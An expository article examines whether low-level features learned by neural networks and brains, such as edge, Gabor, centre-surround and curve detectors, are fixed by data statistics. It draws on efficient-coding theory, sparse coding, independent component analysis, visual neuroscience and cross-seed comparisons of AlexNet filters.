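# Objectivity of low-level features in neural networks: edge detectors, curve detectors and letter statistics

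## What it means for a learned feature to be objective

An artificial neural network learns from examples by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how each unit responds to its input. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activity (a weighted combination of units), responds to. No programmer decides what the individual units will detect, yet when researchers train networks on photographs and inspect the first layer, they keep finding small striped patterns that respond to edges and patches that respond to a contrast between two colours. Language models, which learn to predict text, pick up the frequencies of words and letters early in training. Perhaps the data alone determine these recurring features, so that any system learning from the same data would arrive at the same ones, or perhaps the features also reflect how people build, train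 and measure networks.

Alex Altair, who works on the theory of agents, guesses that the concepts at the bottom of the hierarchy form an objective set. His examples are the first layer of an image network, the neurons of the retina and of V1 (the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes), letter frequencies, and the division of a string of text into words. He is less sure about concepts a few levels up. Curve detectors may be universal, but the ways systems combine them look less obviously objective to him. He is more confident again about objects such as cats and trees. He also allows for some variation in the bottom set, which he compares to choosing a basis of n vectors for an n-dimensional space, where it almost doesn't matter which vectors one picks.

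### Filters and what they respond to

A filter is a small grid of weights. A convolutional layer lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it shifts the filter and repeats these steps until the filter has covered the whole image. In machine learning, this operation is called convolution.

*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, applies a filter to an image six pixels high and eight wide. White is 1, black is 0, and every row is 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. The filter, [1, −1], subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. Each row of the output is 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, with 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 elsewhere. If the image is turned on its side, the output is zero everywhere, because the filter detects only vertical edges.

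The chapter then recovers the filter by training. From random starting weights, ten steps of gradient descent yield about [1.04, −0.93] in one software library, and [0.99, −0.99], [1.06, −0.91] and [1.01, −0.95] in three others. The four runs reached nearly the same filter because the layer was trained to reproduce the edge filter's own output, and only [1, −1] does that exactly. An ordinary image classifier is trained with correct answers only for its last layer, so it is much less obvious that different runs would learn the same first-layer filters.

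A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. In this example it is two pixels, and for a unit on top of two stacked layers of 2×2 filters it is nine. The term comes from neurophysiology, and people also use it for the pattern within that region that the unit responds to most strongly.

A Gabor filter is a set of stripes that fades out from its centre. As a formula it is a bell curve multiplied by a wave:

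g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after rotation by an angle θ, which sets the orientation of the stripes. The stripes' width depends on λ and their position on φ, while σ and γ set the size and elongation of the whole patch. Such a filter responds to edges and bars of one orientation and width. The review *Towards a theory of computation in the visual* (2016) reports that Gabor filters fit the simple cells of V1 well, and that computational models of V1 typically include a set of these filters with stripes of many orientations, widths and positions.

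A centre-surround filter responds to a spot that is brighter or darker than the ring around it. A crude version is a 3×3 grid with 8 in the middle and −1 in the other eight cells. It gives zero on a uniform patch and 8 on a single white pixel against black. Rotating the patch by a quarter turn does not change the response, so the filter does not distinguish horizontal from vertical.

Dive into Deep Learning notes that learned filters resemble receptive fields in the brain, and takes this as a sign "that we are on the right track". This inference is common, but how well the resemblance supports it depends on which of several claims one is making.

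### Recurring, fixed by the data, needed

A feature is recurrent if it forms again in separately trained networks. It is objective if one could in principle work out what it is from the data, up to a harmless choice of coordinates, whatever system does the learning. It is necessary if every good learner must have it. Recurrence does not imply objectivity, and objectivity does not imply necessity, although people easily make both inferences.

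Researchers who study the insides of networks use "universality" for a claim about recurrence. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as one of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They took it as widely accepted that first layers learn Gabor filters, and asked why the same should not happen in deeper layers. Their leading example, the curve detector, is an early feature, but the units they examined are in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. These units respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels and draw mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. They fall in the region where Altair is unsure, and Olah and colleagues called their own evidence of recurrence across networks anecdotal.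 They also pointed out a difficulty in establishing recurrence, which is that a unit for fur texture and a unit for dog bodies could correlate strongly while being importantly different features.

A feature can recur across networks without being objective. If a hundred networks start from identical random filters and keep their first layers frozen throughout training, their filters will match perfectly even though the data never influenced them. Real cases are less obvious. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay of May 2026, compares convergence in networks to that of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies because both had to move fast through water. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look quite different. Networks might likewise agree because they share an architecture and a style of training.

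In the essay's main example, standard image classifiers and people largely agree about what an apple is in ordinary photographs, but a barely perceptible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. Fooling these classifiers took changes that people could recognise too, such as a dark contour that makes a cloud look like a snowy mountain. The close agreement with human vision therefore depended on a choice about how the classifier takes in an image, and tests on ordinary photographs alone would not have shown this.

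Objectivity also does not imply necessity. The average brightness of a collection of photographs is a fact about the data, but a classifier can tell cats from dogs without representing it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay sceptical of convergence, gives a more detailed example. A program moves a cursor around a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels and can flip the pixel under it. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A short program would use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", but a longer one can list what to do at each of the 36 positions and get a perfect score without either concept. Such a list is practical only because the grid is small. For photographs it would be impossibly long, so a learner with limited memory has to find some kind of summary, though this does not settle whether all learners must find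 the same one.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, learned features will largely be objective. John Wentworth sets out three claims in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis: project intro*. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a much smaller summary. The second is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same summaries, and the third is that these summaries are the concepts people use. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its energy, volume and number of molecules are enough for most predictions at a distance. Universality, as Olah and colleagues state it, is only the claim that features recur. Wentworth adds a reason why they would, which is that the summaries come from the world.

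Wentworth allows that some minds may not need every natural concept. Islanders near the equator may never form a concept of snow, but on his view those who do will find no continuum of slightly different snow-concepts to choose from. In the terms above, the concept is objective but not necessary. John Maxwell, replying to the post, distinguished the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is a unique set of them, and thought that rival scientific schools counted against uniqueness. Wentworth's hypothesis is mainly about things like trees and gases. Edge filters are simpler, and researchers can measure both the data and the learned feature in detail.

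"Fixed by the data" is also a weaker claim than "fixed by the world". *An ontology of representations: limits of universality* argues that current AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world as human instruments and theories filter it. This applies equally to edge filters. Photographs come from cameras that people designed for human eyes and pointed at things people find interesting, so even a filter fully determined by a set of photographs could depend partly on the photographer's choices.

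### What researchers can vary

Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing something about the learner or its data and checking whether the feature survives. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) treat changing the seed (the number that sets a network's random starting weights) as the smallest such change. Agreement between seeds is then a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect under larger changes.

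| What differs between the learners | What agreement would then count against |
|---|---|
| Seed | The feature is an accident of the starting weights |
| Architecture | It follows from the size of the filters or the wiring of the layers |
| Training objective | It follows from the task, for instance naming objects |
| Data | It follows from quirks of one dataset |
| Species | It is peculiar to artificial networks |

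Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that if several strong models learn from one dataset and end up alike, they may just have learned the same quirks of that dataset. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence of shared features of the world, and agreement between a vision model and a language model is better still. The choice of test also matters. Minyoung Huh compared vision and language models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, and Alexei Efros of Berkeley objected that the pictures and text contained very similar information by design.

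Two systems can also differ so much that their failure to learn the same feature is not evidence against its objectivity. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two systems that observe the same scene, one through a colour camera and one through a black-and-white camera. If the second has no concept of blue, hardly anyone would conclude that blue is unnatural. Likewise, a network trained only on greyscale images may learn no colour filters, but this doesn't show that colour filters are unnatural. However, the essay also requires the systems to have similar surroundings, constraints and goals, and with all these conditions the hypothesis comes close to the claim that identical systems behave identically.

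In a reply to the essay, Wentworth accepted only part of the list. He agreed that learners must face mostly the same environment, but said their sensors can differ if the learners are capable enough. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but came to use both concepts. He also said that if systems with fairly general capabilities failed to converge under different goals and constraints, that would be one of the standard ways to falsify his hypothesis. Small image classifiers lack such capabilities, so if two of them learned different edge filters, that would be evidence against Altair's guess about the bottom level but only very weak evidence against Wentworth's hypothesis.

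### The same span, no filter in common

Altair's remark about the choice of basis is easiest to see with two filters on a 2×2-pixel patch. Suppose network A has learned filters A1 and A2, and network B has learned filters B1 and B2.

| Filter | Top row | Bottom row | Edge it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Vertical |
| A2 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | Horizontal |
| B1 | 1.41, 0 | 0, −1.41 | Diagonal |
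| B2 | 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0 | The other diagonal |

Networks A and B have no filter in common. Ignoring sign, the highest correlation between a filter of A and a filter of B is 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees. But B's pair of filters is A's pair rotated by 45 degrees, so B1 is (A1 + A2)/√2 and B2 is (A2 − A1)/√2. Reversing the rotation gives A1 = (B1 − B2)/√2 and A2 = (B1 + B2)/√2. Each network's filter responses can therefore be calculated from the other's. On a patch that is white on the left and black on the right, for example, A's filters give 2 and 0 and B's give 1.41 and −1.41.

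The span of a group of filters is the set of patterns they can express together, and a basis is one choice of filters that expresses it. A and B have the same span but different bases. If the next layer only takes weighted sums, it can undo the rotation by adjusting its own weights, and the rest of the network can stay the same. Two networks can therefore differ when compared filter by filter but match when compared by span.

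Gurnee and colleagues compared language models by finding each neuron's best match in another network. As a check, they also found its best match among random mixtures of that network's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal only if the real neurons matched it much better than the mixtures did, and between 1 and 5% of neurons passed.

The choice of basis can, however, affect what information a network keeps. Most networks set negative filter outputs to zero. For a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, A's filters give −2 and 0, which become 0 and 0, the same output as for a blank patch. B's filters give −1.41 and 1.41, which become 0 and 1.41, so the patch remains distinguishable from a blank one. Trained first layers often avoid this loss by having pairs of Gabor filters, one the negative of the other.

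A shared span can also be worthless as evidence. A 2×2 patch of grey pixels has four dimensions, and any four linearly independent filters span all of them, even if the filters were chosen at random. Altair's comparison with n vectors in n dimensions, taken literally, describes this case, in which two layers would share a span whatever data they were trained on. A shared span is evidence only when the filters span less than the whole space. Even then, it would not explain why networks repeatedly learn neat, localised stripes, since countless mixtures of those stripes have the same span. Something else has to favour the stripes, and a leading candidate is a bias towards having only a few filters respond to any one patch.

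## Retina and visual cortex: filters predicted from image statistics

The idea that a preference for few active filters could produce stripes comes from research on animal vision. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that the early stages of the senses remove redundancy, the part of a signal that can be predicted from the rest. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a signal that listed every point separately would be mostly repetition. If this hypothesis, called efficient coding, is right, one should be able to calculate a cell's filter from photographs without recording from the cell, which is roughly what it would take for the filter to be objective.

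### Round filters in the eye, striped filters in the cortex

The retina's output comes from ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Once the eye has adapted to the light level, a ganglion cell's firing rate is close to a weighted sum of the light falling on a small patch of the retina (reviewed in Atick, 1992, *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*). The cell works much like a centre-surround filter at one position. On-centre cells respond to a bright spot in a darker ring, and off-centre cells respond to a dark spot in a brighter ring.

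Physiologists measure these filters with gratings, patterns of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. They find the lowest contrast that produces a set response, then repeat this with wider and narrower stripes. In bright light, sensitivity peaks at stripes of medium width, but in dim light this peak disappears and sensitivity falls as the stripes get narrower.

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the middle of the brain to V1. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 cells respond to a bar or edge at one particular orientation. Those they called simple cells behave roughly like linear filters. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, mapped simple cells in anaesthetised macaques by showing a rapid sequence of gratings and working out which ones made each cell fire. An eye movement of a thirtieth of a degree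 could spoil a map, so Ringach kept only 70 of the 107 measurements. Gabor functions fitted the remaining maps well. Some maps had several long stripes, but others were almost round blobs, from cells with little preference for any orientation.

### Deriving the retinal filter

The derivation treats an image as a sum of gratings. A grating's spatial frequency, f, is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, so fine detail has a high frequency. The power at a frequency is the variance that gratings of that frequency contribute to the image. In 1987 David Field found that the power in natural scenes falls as about 1/f², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter.

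Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, took the retina's goal to be a signal whose parts are as statistically independent as noise permits. For a linear filter, and ignoring noise for now, this means whitening: the output should have the same power at every frequency. A filter with sensitivity K(f) multiplies the power by K(f)², which gives

K(f)² × 1/f² = constant, and therefore K(f) ∝ f.

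To whiten its input, the filter has to amplify detail in proportion to its spatial frequency, f. Atick tested this by multiplying sensitivities measured in bright light by 1/f. The result was flat, as whitening predicts, up to the frequency at which sensitivity peaks, and fell beyond it.

The fall is due to noise. Light arrives as separate photons, and the random variation in their number adds about the same noise power at every frequency. Suppose the noise power is 1% of the signal power at f = 1. At f = 10 the signal power is a hundred times smaller, so it equals the noise power. Whitening multiplies both by 100 there, which leaves an output that is half noise. A good filter therefore stops amplifying at some frequency below f = 10.

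Atick's version first suppresses the noisy frequencies and then whitens what is left. Write R(f) for the power spectrum of images, N² for the power of the noise that arrives with the light, N₀² for the power of noise added later in the retina, and M(f) for the smoothing, which includes the blur of the eye's own optics. The predicted sensitivity, up to a constant, is

M(f) / √( M(f)² · (R(f) + N²) + N₀² ).

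At low frequencies R is much larger than either noise term, M cancels, and the formula reduces to 1/√R, which is proportional to f. At high frequencies R has little effect, and sensitivity falls as M falls. The sensitivity curve therefore rises with frequency, peaks and then falls.

The last step is to turn this curve back into a pattern of weights on the retina. Sensitivity is low for very wide stripes, so the positive and negative weights nearly cancel over an evenly lit area. It is also low for very fine stripes, so the weights change gradually from one receptor to the next. Since the curve is the same for every orientation, the simplest compact pattern with these properties is a round positive centre surrounded by a negative ring, or the reverse.

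The same formula accounts for the change in dim light. With fewer photons, the noise is larger relative to the signal, so smoothing takes over at lower frequencies and the peak disappears. Atick compared the predictions with human contrast sensitivity at a series of light levels and found good agreement. The review calls this a parameter-free prediction, which is true in the sense that nothing was readjusted between light levels, but five constants had to be set beforehand. The comparison was with whole observers, and Atick expected a looser match to single cells because the theory describes the combined output of all the cells.

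The argument is also incomplete, because the power spectrum determines how strongly a filter should respond to each grating but not how the gratings line up within the filter. Getting a round centre and ring also requires assuming that the filter is compact and symmetrical and that neighbouring cells have the same filter at shifted positions. Graham, Chandler and Field (2006), in *Can the theory of "whitening" explain the center-surround properties*, argued that there are two distinct hypotheses about why the retina's response spectrum should be flat. Recordings only partly support whitening. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, tested the theory on 152 salamander ganglion cells responding to natural movies. The cells' firing rates were less correlated than the movies, but significant correlations remained.

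Colour vision shows that the predicted filters depend on the animal's receptors as well as on the scene, because ganglion cells receive only what the receptors pass on. The peak sensitivities of the red-sensitive and green-sensitive receptors are only about 30 nanometres apart in macaques, compared with about 90 in goldfish, so red and green signals are much more alike in the macaque. Hardly anyone had measured the correlation between these signals, so Atick assumed values of 0.85 for primates and 0.2 for goldfish. With these values, the theory predicts goldfish cells that compare red with green at every point of their receptive field, and primate cells with a red centre and a green surround, or the reverse, which matches the difference physiologists had found.

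### Why whitening cannot select edges

Whitening does not lead on to the oriented filters of V1, and a few lines of algebra explain why. List the pixels of a patch as a vector x with mean zero, and let C be its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each pixel and the covariance of each pair. Let the rows of a matrix W be the filters. Their outputs, Wx, have covariance WCWᵀ, and the filters whiten the patch if WCWᵀ = I, the identity matrix. Now apply any rotation U, for which UUᵀ = I:

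(UW) C (UW)ᵀ = U (WCWᵀ) Uᵀ = U I Uᵀ = I.

The rotated filters whiten the patch just as well. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, both of the following pairs of filters give uncorrelated outputs with variance 1.

| Pair | First filter | Second filter | What the pair computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | 0.51, 0.51 | 2.24, −2.24 | Average brightness, and the contrast between the pixels |
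| Symmetric | 1.94, −1.22 | −1.22, 1.94 | Each pixel minus part of its neighbour |

The symmetric pair is a tiny version of a centre-surround filter, and a rotation by 45 degrees turns it into the other pair. The number of independent angles in a rotation grows quickly with the number of pixels. For a 12×12-pixel patch there are 10,296, and second-order statistics do not determine any of them.

*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) compared several members of this family on photographs. Principal component analysis, which requires the filters to be at right angles, produced gratings that fill the whole patch. Symmetric whitening produced centre-surround filters with a centre only one pixel wide. (In Atick and Redlich's account, the noise term widens the centre.) Both sets whiten perfectly, but neither contains localised edge detectors.

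Second-order statistics determine the product WᵀW, which must equal the inverse of C. This product sets the filters' combined sensitivity to any given pattern but does not determine the individual filters, as with the two pairs of edge filters on a 2×2 patch.

Second-order statistics also don't capture edges. An edge is a place where gratings of many frequencies line up, but the power spectrum records only how strong each grating is. Shifting each grating in a photograph by a random amount removes the edges and leaves the spectrum unchanged. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, noted that principal components calculated from these scrambled images look identical to those from the originals.

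### Sparse coding and independent components

Whitened Gaussian data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so if pixel values followed a Gaussian distribution, the search could go no further. In photographs, however, most small patches are fairly smooth and a few contain a strong edge, so an edge filter's output is usually near zero and occasionally large. Kurtosis measures this tendency. On the scale used here, it is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and positive for one with a sharp peak and long tails.

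Kurtosis can single out one rotation where correlation cannot. If two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, have equal variance and an excess kurtosis of 3 each, rotating them by 45 degrees gives (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These are still uncorrelated and have the same variance, but their excess kurtosis is only 1.5, because a mixture of independent signals is closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. A method that selects for peaked, long-tailed outputs will therefore rotate the filters back to recover s₁ and s₂.

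Olshausen and Field built this preference into a method called sparse coding. It describes each patch I(x, y) as a sum of learned patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ, and minimises

E = Σ [ I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y) ]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels. The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns, with λ setting its weight and σ the scale of the coefficients. One choice for S is the absolute value. A single coefficient of 1 then costs 1 (taking σ as 1), while two coefficients of 0.71, which have the same total when squared, cost 1.42. Two other penalty functions gave similar results. For each patch the program finds the best coefficients, and over many patches it gradually changes the patterns to reduce the error.

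Olshausen and Field took 16×16 training patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, which they had whitened and smoothed. The 192 patterns started from random values, and after about 400,000 patches nearly all of them had become localised, oriented stripes at several scales. On average, they responded to a frequency range of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. For simple cells, the range is about 1.5 octaves and the length is about twice the width.

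A preference for sparseness does not produce stripes by itself. Olshausen and Field also trained the system on artificial images made from a few isolated pixels, full-width gratings or Gabor patches. In each case it learned the components they had used to make the images. The learner was the same each time, so the differences in features came from the data. These controls are the best evidence in the efficient-coding work that edge filters come from the structure of images.

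Bell and Sejnowski started from a different aim, which was to make the outputs statistically independent. Two outputs are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, so that their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. This is much stronger than being uncorrelated. Their version of independent component analysis passes each output u through an S-shaped function, g(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which squeezes it between 0 and 1, and then maximises the joint entropy

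H( g(u₁), …, g(uₙ) ), with u = Wx.

Entropy measures how evenly values spread over their possible range. Dependence between outputs lowers their joint entropy because it makes some combinations rarer than they would be if the outputs were independent. Raising the joint entropy therefore pushes the filters towards independent outputs.

Bell and Sejnowski trained filters on 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. They whitened the patches first, so training mainly had to find a rotation. Most of the 144 resulting filters were localised and oriented. The filters' outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 4.5 for symmetric whitening and 3.74 for principal components. Training from several random starting points gave similar filters.

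Both methods produce localised, oriented filters, but at first most of Bell and Sejnowski's responded to very fine detail, whereas Olshausen and Field's covered a range of scales. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their method on Olshausen and Field's preprocessed photographs, they also got Gabor-like patterns at several scales, so part of the difference came from image preprocessing. Both methods assume that the outputs have peaked, long-tailed distributions. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged that a method without this assumption would find a few components with flatter, shorter-tailed distributions.

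### How well the predictions fit the cortex

In early comparisons, the independent components of natural images matched the receptive fields of V1 simple cells in length, proportions and how narrowly they were tuned to orientation, although the components were clustered at the finest scales the pixel grid allowed. Ringach pointed out that these comparisons had used one-dimensional measurements of the cells, and compared complete two-dimensional receptive field shapes instead.

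Ringach divided the length and width of each filter by the width of one cycle of its stripes. This puts round blobs near zero and filters with many stripes farther away, whatever their size or orientation. Both sparse coding and independent component analysis predicted more stripes than the macaque cells had. Neither produced the blob-like cells with weak orientation preferences that are common in monkey V1.

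This counts against the simple view that natural images plus a general principle of efficiency determine the cortex's filters. It does not count against efficient coding in general, because researchers can change the learner and keep the images. They later trained a sparse-coding network of spiking units on natural images, with each connection changing using only the signals available at that connection. The network reproduced the full range of simple-cell shapes, including blobs. But if changing the learner brought the blobs back, then the images alone did not determine whether blobs would appear.

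Another objection is that edge filters remove little more redundancy than other whitening filters. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much redundancy various whitening filters remove from small patches of natural scenes. In greyscale images, whitening with a randomly chosen rotation removed about 3.13 bits per pixel. Independent component analysis, which searches for the best rotation, removed only 0.08 bits more, or 2.4% of the total. The share was 3.2% for colour images, and the advantage remained small with larger patches.

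Eichhorn and colleagues then tested how well different statistical models describe the patches. One model had just two adjustable numbers after whitening and treated all rotations as equivalent, so its results didn't depend on the shape of the filters. Encoding greyscale images took an average of 1.65 bits per pixel with this model and 1.85 with the model based on independent components. So photographs contain a good deal of structure beyond pairwise correlations, but oriented filters capture little of it.

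This result is close to Altair's remark that it almost doesn't matter which basis one picks. It weakens the claim that an efficient visual system would have to use edge filters, because a brain with randomly rotated whitening filters would do almost as well by this measure. The edge basis is still not arbitrary, because localised, oriented filters do slightly better than the alternatives and independent component analysis reliably finds them. The cortex may use edge filters for other reasons, such as the energy needed to keep many cells active, but those reasons come from the brain's biology rather than from image statistics.

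Networks can also develop these filters without any explicit goal of efficiency. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, trained a network to classify small greyscale photographs and allowed it only one filter in its first stage. That filter became a round centre-surround pattern, with a correlation of 0.94 with a standard formula for such cells. The 64 filters in the next layer came to resemble Gabor filters. A single filter that favoured one orientation would pass on other edges poorly, which may be why it became round, and a model with a retina-like bottleneck develops the same idea. Ordinary image classifiers whiten their input approximately too, as Chowers and Weiss (2022) found in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*

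### Oriented cells without images

Ten years before sparse coding, Linsker (1986), in *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, obtained oriented cells from a network that never received an image and had no preferred orientation specified in its set-up. The network has several layers, and each cell takes input from a group of cells in the previous layer. Connections change by Hebb's rule, growing stronger when the cells at their two ends tend to be active together.

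The first layer's activity can be purely random, with no correlation between cells, so all of the structure in later layers comes from the wiring and the learning rule. Neighbouring cells in the second layer receive input from overlapping groups of first-layer cells, which makes their activity correlated. The learning rule acts on these correlations and changes them again for the layer above. After several layers, centre-surround cells appear, followed in higher layers by cells that respond best to one orientation.

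Finding oriented filters in a brain or a network does not by itself show that they were learned from images, because Linsker's model develops orientation selectivity without any image data. Scale-space theory also derives similar filters from symmetry requirements, without using image statistics. Linsker's model does not refute the sparse-coding explanation, since it is a different learner from Olshausen and Field's, whose filters they showed to depend on its data. Deciding which learner is closer to an animal requires evidence about how the animal's visual system develops.

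Hubel and Wiesel found orientation-selective cells in very young kittens with no visual experience, so learning from natural images cannot fully explain this selectivity in cats. Genes might specify the wiring directly, or the cells might learn from activity that the visual system generates on its own before the eyes open. Miller and colleagues (1999) reviewed the evidence on whether such activity guides the development of orientation selectivity. There is good evidence that activity matters for a related property, the tendency of V1 cells to respond mainly to one eye, because blocking retinal activity during the normal period of development prevents the inputs from the two eyes from separating.

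Efficient coding could still apply if the visual system learns from spontaneous activity instead of images. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (2008) tests this idea by applying whitening and independent component analysis to 10,000 patches of simulated spontaneous activity, then fitting Gabor functions to the resulting filters. Filters learned from different patterns can look much alike and still differ measurably, for instance in how narrowly they are tuned to orientation. A rough resemblance to V1 is therefore weak evidence about which data a system learned from. Evolution might also have shaped the spontaneous patterns to prepare the cortex for natural scenes, in which case image statistics would have influenced the cortex over many generations instead of within one lifetime.

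In an experiment published in 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper changed the images that kittens saw. They kept the kittens in darkness except for several hours a day inside a tall cylinder painted with black and white stripes. Some kittens saw only vertical stripes and others only horizontal ones, and a wide collar kept them from seeing their bodies. When the researchers later recorded from cells in V1, nearly all the cells preferred orientations close to the one the kitten had seen, and almost none were tuned to the perpendicular orientation. The kittens also behaved as if they could not see edges at that orientation.

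Later attempts to repeat this experiment, which on its own seems to strongly support the view that the data determine the filters, gave mixed results. In 1975 Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk did not find the effect when they sampled cells more systematically and without knowing how each animal had been raised. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel and colleagues avoided the problem of sampling a few cells at a time by imaging the cortex of kittens raised among stripes of one orientation. Cells preferring that orientation took up as much as twice the area of cells preferring the perpendicular one, but cells for orientations the kittens had never seen were still there. On this evidence, visual experience changes how many cells prefer each orientation, but cells can develop a preference for some orientation without it.

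## AlexNet: comparing first-layer filters across training runs

Researchers can train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and compare the filters each run learns. One of the first networks they compared this way was AlexNet, an image classifier that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2012. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

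AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each is 11 pixels high and 11 wide, with separate weights for red, green and blue, for a total of 363 weights. After training, most are either Gabor filters of various orientations and widths or blobs of colour. The training rewarded only naming the right category, with no explicit reward for sparse or independent outputs as in sparse coding. Since 96 filters can span at most 96 of the 363 dimensions, two such layers could easily have different spans, so a shared span would be real evidence here.

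### Colour on one processor, edges on the other

Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on two graphics processors, splitting its early layers between them. Each processor held 48 of the first-layer filters, and the two halves exchanged no data until after the second layer. One half learned mostly black-and-white Gabor filters, and the other learned mostly colour detectors. The researchers saw this division in every training run, although the colour detectors were not always on the same processor.

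The division recurs reliably, but it exists only because the hardware required the network to be split into halves. In an ordinary, unsplit layer, a colour filter is equally likely to occupy any position. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) suggests that the halves specialise through a feedback loop. If one half happens to start with slightly more colour filters, the second-layer units above them learn to combine colours, and training then favours more colour filters in that half. The paper offers this as an intuition and did not test it directly.

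The loop does not explain why the halves always divide by colour. Voss and colleagues found the same division when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures, and when they trained on Places, a dataset of scene photographs. They then examined InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers have no split, and looked for the main patterns in how strongly first-layer units connect to second-layer units. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate coarse filters from fine ones.

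If so, a layer with more than two branches should also divide by fineness. Voss and colleagues built a small network with four branches, whose filters came out as fine black-and-white in the first, medium and mostly black-and-white in the second, medium colour in the third, and coarse colour in the fourth. The architecture therefore determines whether there are separate groups and how many, but the groups follow a division already present in the connections of an unsplit network.

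### Matching filters one to one

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues removed the processor split from AlexNet and trained four copies from different random seeds. The copies, Net1 to Net4, each classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the test photographs correctly.

Comparing them takes some care because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two filters, along with their outgoing connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore identified corresponding units by their responses. They ran the networks on the same photographs and, for every pair of units from two networks, calculated the correlation

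c = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y),

where X and Y are the two units' responses at the same place in the same image, E is the average over places and images, and μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the responses rise and fall together exactly, even if one is always ten times as strong.

They then paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in Net1 its most correlated partner in Net2, and several units may share a partner. One-to-one matching allows each unit only one partner and maximises the total correlation. Suppose two units in each network have these correlations:

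| | Net2, unit c | Net2, unit d |
|---|---|---|
| Net1, unit a | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Net1, unit b | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Semi-matching pairs both a and b with c, for an average of about 0.93. One-to-one matching has to pair a with d and b with c, and the average falls to 0.60. The score for a is low because Net1 uses two units where Net2 uses one, even though Net2 has the feature. For most first-layer units in the real networks, both methods chose the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse, and Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units for the same group of patterns.

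The best first-layer pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Agreement was lower in the deeper convolutional layers:

| Convolutional layer | Net1 units with no Net2 partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

In the first layer, 17% is about 16 filters. Li and colleagues repeated the pairing with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one filter's response reduces uncertainty about another's. It can therefore detect nonlinear relationships. Seven of the eight best first-layer pairs stayed the same.

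The other 83% of the filters may still differ between the two networks, because a correlation of 0.5 means that one response accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Even the two pairs of edge filters on a 2×2 patch, which have no filter in common, can pass this threshold. Correlations are also higher because photographs are smooth. If neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.9, the responses of a filter that reads only the first pixel and a filter that reads only the second also correlate at 0.9, even though their weights don't overlap.

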